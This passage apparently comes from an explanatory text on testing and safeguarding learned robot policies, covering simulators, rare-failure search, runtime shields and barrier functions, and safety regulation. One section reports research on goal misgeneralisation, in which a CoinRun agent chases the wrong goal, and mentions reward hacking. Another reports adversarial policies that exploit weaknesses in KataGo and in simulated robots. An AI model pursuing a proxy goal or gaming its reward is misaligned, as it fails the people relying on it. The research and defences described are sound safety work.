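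The size and direction of the bias also vary between simulators. Policies scored slightly higher in the model from *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) than on real robots, but lower in the Veo model. Engineers therefore have to measure each simulator's bias with real trials, which the simulator was supposed to replace, before they can use its success rates as predictions. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its agreement with reality on only one task, moving a carrot to a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both, a result that even a fairly inaccurate simulator could have reproduced.

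### Solving a simulator or using it as a proxy

A simulated score can measure either a finished policy or the process by which a robot learned it. In *Position*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue that researchers often confuse the two. Some want to *solve* a simulator, which means finding the best policy for the simulated task by any means. Others use the simulator as a *proxy* for learning after deployment, where the robot has only one world to learn in and its mistakes have consequences it can't undo.

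A program that learns in a simulator can run many copies of it and return to any earlier state, which a deployed robot can't do. The learning algorithm PQN usually trains on many copies of a game, and it learned much more slowly when Vandergrift and colleagues limited it to one. Researchers who chose PQN for a robot because of its published speed could find it much slower than they expected.

When a simulator stands in for the real world, Vandergrift and colleagues recommend counting the rewards earned during learning. Suppose a robot breaks 200 glasses while it learns to load a dishwasher, and then loads 100 glasses without breaking any. A test of the finished policy would give it a perfect score and leave out the 200 broken glasses. They object for the same reason to the usual way of tuning an algorithm's settings, in which researchers try many settings in the simulator, keep the best and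 ignore the losses from the others.

Vandergrift and colleagues treat training a policy in simulation and then moving it to a robot as a third case. ANYmal's training on 4,096 simulated robots is therefore legitimate, since nobody claims that a real robot could learn that way. Their argument applies more directly to systems that learn on hardware. Readers can't always tell from the context which goal a paper has, and they give Dreamer as an example. Dreamer learned a model of the game Minecraft, as a robot would have to do, but it trained on 64 copies of the game, and its developers suggested that the ability could help robots learn in the real world.

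### Looking for rare failures

Engineers can find rare failures faster by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car in one of every 10,000 simulated trips, and the car hits the pedestrian in one of every 10 such cases. The crash rate is then one in 100,000 trips, so ordinary simulation would need about 10 million trips to produce 100 crashes.

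If the engineers put a pedestrian in front of the car on every trip, 1,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. They then weight each crash by how often the situation really occurs:

(100 / 1,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 100,000.

This is called *importance sampling*, and here it gives the same estimate with a ten-thousandth of the trips. A program can also learn which situations to create. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

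The estimate depends on knowing how often pedestrians really step out. If they step out once in 1,000 trips, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The method also can't measure a danger that the simulator leaves out, such as a mattress falling from a lorry.

Other searches look for any failure without estimating how often it occurs. The Gemini Robotics Team used image-editing software to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace, then ran a policy in the Veo model from those pictures. In the simulation, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to close it. The team reproduced both failures with a real robot and props. This kind of search is particularly useful because it puts nobody in danger and because neither failure is visible until the robot moves.

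The model can make mistakes, such as showing objects appearing from nowhere when the gripper touches something small, so engineers have to confirm each failure on a real robot. People also have to score the videos. Engineers may still miss failures that depend on precise contact or take longer than the eight seconds each episode lasts.

A falsification search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the policy is safe. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to its results either, because the rule requires trials drawn at random from the conditions of use, and a search chooses its trials deliberately.

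### A wrong goal that earns full marks

Some failures are common, but the usual test misses them because it contains none of the situations that cause them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained agent often ran past it to the end. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its ability but was pursuing the wrong goal.

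This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for collecting the coin. But "collect the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so neither the reward nor a test on a million new levels of the same kind could distinguish the two goals.

The Gemini Robotics Team saw something similar in a robot policy. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead. The policy may not have recognised the brush, so the error isn't clear evidence of a wrong goal, but a test with only familiar objects would have missed it.

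More varied training can help. Langosco and colleagues found that agents skipped the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Engineers can add this variation only if they think of moving the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) reported an agent that learned to collect the moved coins without any new reward information, though their result was limited to this one game.

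Another defence is to change the training objective. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000. A policy that always runs to the end then averages 99.9%, so ordinary training puts almost no pressure on it to change. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the policy's own score. This policy's regret is 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in the unusual one, so training that minimises the largest regret concentrates on the unusual level.

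Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In simple grid worlds, domain randomisation produced policies with the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the best policy, and they still need at least a few levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

### A strong player with a weakness

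KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any person. It learned mainly by playing against itself, so almost all its opponents were programs with a similar style. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

The second program, called an *adversarial policy*, was weak enough that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by steering games towards an unusual kind of position that KataGo misjudged. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. KataGo's average results had not revealed this weakness, because ordinary opponents rarely led it into such positions.

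The problem found in board games also occurs with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned sports by self-play. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper often won by moving oddly on the ground, which made the kicker lose control. It seldom won by blocking the ball. Skild AI's soccer-playing robots also learned against recent versions of themselves, so wins against ordinary opponents wouldn't rule out a similar weakness.

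Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on positions in which the attack had worked, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some versions resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, winning between 78% and 91% of games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one.

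A household robot may never meet an opponent trained over millions of games to defeat it, so these win rates don't predict its everyday failures. They matter more for a delivery robot or driverless car that people may deliberately try to confuse. After engineers repair a policy, they have to test it against a newly trained attacker, because recordings of the old attack show only how to defeat the old policy.

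## Runtime safeguards and safety certification

Engineers can't yet prove that a large learned policy is safe, and trials would take too long to show that its dangerous failures are rare enough. They can still limit what a bad command does by putting a simpler program between the policy and the motors to check commands while the robot runs. A proof then has to cover only that program and a model of the robot, however large the policy is.

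Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes a *control envelope*, a list of which actions are acceptable in which situations. Engineers prove that any controller that stays inside the envelope keeps the system safe indefinitely. According to Mitsch, tools that instead follow a network's behaviour step by step can guarantee safety for seconds at most, which is too short to cover a flight of several hours.

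### Shields that reject actions

A *shield* is a program that blocks any action that would take the robot out of a set of states known to be safe. Take a warehouse cart on a track divided into cells. At each step, the cart keeps its speed or changes it by one, then moves that many cells. At speed 3 it must cover another 2 + 1 = 3 cells before it can stop. At speed v, with d free cells ahead, it is safe if

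d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

With three free cells ahead and a speed of 3, the cart could keep its speed and reach the last free cell without a collision, but it could slow only to 2 on the next step and would then crash. The shield therefore rejects that action and slows the cart to 2 now, which leaves one free cell, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

To build the shield, engineers have to know how each action changes the state, even under the worst disturbance, and the robot's sensors have to locate the obstacles accurately. If the sensor reports three more free cells than there are, the shield lets the cart keep its speed and the cart crashes. Engineers can subtract three cells from every reading, but only if they know the error never exceeds three. An oily floor has a similar effect, because the cart no longer slows as the model predicts. If somebody steps onto the track one cell ahead of a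 cart at speed 3, no safe action is left, and the shield can only reduce the speed of the collision.

The set of safe states can also become too large to calculate. The cart has only 505 states if it has five possible speeds and 0 to 100 free cells ahead, but a robot with many joints has far too many to list. Marzari and colleagues found that researchers had demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states.

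Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that the robot explores without crashing. Mitsch objects that this confines learning to actions that engineers already know to be correct. But a policy trained without the shield may keep requesting actions that the shield rejects, so the robot makes no progress. Mitsch proposes adding the safety margin to the reward. For the cart, the margin after an action is d − v(v − 1)/2. In the example, this is −3 if the cart keeps its speed and 0 if it slows down. The reward therefore penalizes the unsafe action before any collision, and the policy can learn to need the shield less often.

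### Barrier functions that adjust actions

A *control barrier function* allows smaller corrections. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive wherever the robot can still stay safe. (The barrier certificates used in proofs often have the opposite sign.) At each moment, the filter chooses the command u closest to the policy's own command that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, x is the state and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The robot may approach danger, but more and more slowly as h gets smaller. When h reaches 0, the right-hand side is 0 too, so h can't fall any further.

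For a car approaching a wall, x consists of the distance d and the speed v, and u is the acceleration. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 metres per second every second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. The spare distance is therefore a suitable barrier function:

h = d − v²/10.

Since d shrinks at the rate v and v changes at the rate u, ḣ = −v − vu/5. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

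u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

The table shows how this limit applies to a car travelling at 15 metres per second, with α = 1 per second, when the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

| Distance to wall (m) | Spare distance h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37.5 | 7.5 | The request passes unchanged |
| 40 | 17.5 | 0.8 | The car accelerates less |
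| 30 | 7.5 | −2.5 | The car brakes at half strength |
| 22.5 | 0 | −5 | The car brakes fully |
| 20 | −2.5 | −5.8 | The brakes aren't strong enough |

A smaller α makes the filter act earlier. With α = 0.5, the car would already be braking at 40 metres.

In the last row, no safe action is left. The filter prevents the car from getting there through its own actions, but a lorry pulling out 20 metres ahead could put it there. Two requirements can also conflict. If a van is following closely, there may be no acceleration that satisfies both the limit for the wall and the limit for the van.

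A wrong model can be just as dangerous. On a wet road where the car can slow by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs 37.5 metres to stop from this speed. At 30 metres from the wall, a crash is already unavoidable, but the filter calculates that the car has 7.5 metres to spare and brakes at half strength. If the road is dry but the distance sensor reads 5 metres too high, the filter may let the car hit the wall at up to 7 metres per second.

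The car's barrier function follows from a school formula for stopping distance. Nath and colleagues point out that such functions are hard to find for robots with more complicated motion, and that methods for correcting learned plans often assume simplified physics. One common simplification is that the robot can change its speed instantly. Engineers might then use h = d, and with α = 1 the inequality would allow the car to drive at 15 metres per second only 15 metres from the wall. Nath and colleagues also say that a barrier function learned by a neural network encourages safety but doesn't guarantee it.

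### Backup controllers that take over

In the third design, often called *Simplex*, a monitor hands control to a simple, proven controller before the policy can take the robot into a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe. The backup doesn't need to perform the robot's task, so for the car it only has to brake.

The monitor has to allow for what the policy might do before the next check. If it checks ten times a second and the policy can accelerate the car at 2 metres per second squared, the car may travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.2 metres per second between checks. Stopping from that speed takes 23.1 metres, so the monitor must switch once the wall is less than about 24.6 metres away.

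Engineers need a proof that the backup works from every state in which the monitor might call on it. They also need reliable measurements of the current state. If the backup uses the same camera as the policy, both can hit an obstacle that the camera misses. A separate sensor avoids this shared failure, provided rain or darkness doesn't impair both sensors at once.

A monitor can also check whether the model still fits the real system. Mitsch describes ModelPlex, a method that turns a proven model into formulas simple enough to evaluate while the system runs. If the car's speed falls by 0.3 metres per second in a tenth of a second of full braking, when the model predicts 0.5, the proof no longer applies. But if the car is already 24.6 metres from the wall, it can't stop in time, because it now needs 37.5 metres. Mitsch also suggests comparing the safety margins a policy keeps in simulation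 with those it keeps on the real robot, so that engineers notice a reality gap before an accident, but lists this as an open challenge.

A backup controller can also let the robot continue its task instead of stopping it. Nath and colleagues built a verified controller that replaces an unsafe plan with a similar one from its library of proven paths. They tested it in simulation and on a real wheeled robot. Its guarantee requires known equations of motion and a known limit on disturbances, which are much easier to establish for a wheeled robot on a flat floor than for a robot hand folding a shirt.

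All these designs protect only against dangers that engineers have described mathematically. One of the dangerous tasks in Robocurve's tests was to pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. An arm can do this slowly and gently without hitting anything, so a filter that limits position, speed and force would allow it. To block it, engineers would need another learned model to read the labels and detect that the mixture is dangerous.

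### Why stopping is not always safe

The emergency stop on a typical factory arm cuts power to the motors and locks the joints with brakes, so the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to balance, so without power it falls. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, published in July 2026, reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that one of them "can fall over and crush you". If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second.

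Such a robot therefore has to move in order to stop safely. The German company Neura Robotics makes a humanoid of about 80 kilograms that first tries to recover its balance after a fault, such as a knee that stops responding. If it can't, the company's founder says, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new model from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, which leaves it less far to fall.

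Kneeling and collapsing are backup controllers too, and they can fail in the same ways. To kneel, a robot needs some remaining power, enough working joints and clear floor in front of it. If a child is sitting there, neither standing without power nor kneeling is safe.

Some companies avoid the problem by adapting the robot's design or its surroundings. Mint reports that Dexmate puts arms on a wheeled base with the battery at the bottom, and that Cobot's wheeled robots move at walking speed and have limited grip strength. Agility's robots at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. Fort Robotics combines a robot's sensors with others mounted around the workspace, which could detect a person the robot's cameras can't see.

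According to Mint, humanoid makers say they know of no humanoid that has seriously hurt or killed anyone. This is weak evidence of safety, because humanoids are only beginning to enter workplaces and some still work behind barriers. Minor incidents have occurred, including one in China where a performing humanoid kicked a small child.

### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

Safety standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-1, covers the design of industrial robots. It excludes medical robots, household products, and service robots in places open to the public. A humanoid built for a factory may therefore fall within its scope, but the same machine sold for home use would not.

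The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. It applies to robots that need continuous control to stay upright, however many legs or wheels they have. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, explained in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that the industry couldn't easily agree on what counts as a humanoid. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the text and aim to publish it around May 2028.

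Even then it will not cover every hazard. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a planned European version that excludes the hazards of underground use, extreme climates and explosive atmospheres, among others. Yet Mint reports that the Californian company Noble Machines is designing its humanoid partly for mines.

Franklin stressed that standards aren't law, but said companies have little choice but to follow them once customers or regulators ask for certification. A European standard can also gain legal weight. If the European Commission lists it under a law, products that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

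Research has not filled the gap in the meantime. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions. Fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

### Binding law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning if they perform a safety function, so manufacturers can't certify these components alone. The same rule applies when the learning system is built into a machine.

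This rule covers learned systems only when they perform a safety function. If a robot arm uses a learned policy to sort parts, but a conventional circuit stops it when somebody opens the gate, the circuit performs the safety function. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to put a conventional safeguard around a learned policy. The two are harder to separate in a walking robot, because a learned policy that lowers the robot safely to the floor arguably performs a safety function itself. Manufacturers may also dispute whether a network is "self-evolving" if its training ended before the robot left the factory.

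The AI Act, also binding, entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. How the duties apply to a product depends on the law for that product. For aircraft, EASA (2026) explains that Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation.

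### Aviation guidance on reinforcement learning

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later. The comment period has since closed, and Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

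EASA also publishes a concept paper, which gives technical guidance but isn't law. The 2024 edition dealt with AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third edition that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may supervise from a distance or not be present at all. The comment period closed on 12 August.

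This expansion is slow because learned systems are hard to specify fully. Conventional aviation software starts from written requirements, which engineers break down until each part of the program has its own. EASA notes that engineers may not be able to describe a learned system's behaviour fully in this way, since it depends on training data. The agency therefore asks for evidence that the system works safely within a declared range of operating conditions, and for monitoring after it enters service. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough unless that person has a workable role.

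Under EASA's approach, a software tool that an aviation company uses on the ground may not need its own approval if something independent fully checks its output. If people rely on the output unchecked, the company has to show that the tool is trustworthy. Shields and backup controllers rest on similar reasoning, but the exemption doesn't extend to a learned policy that flies an aircraft.
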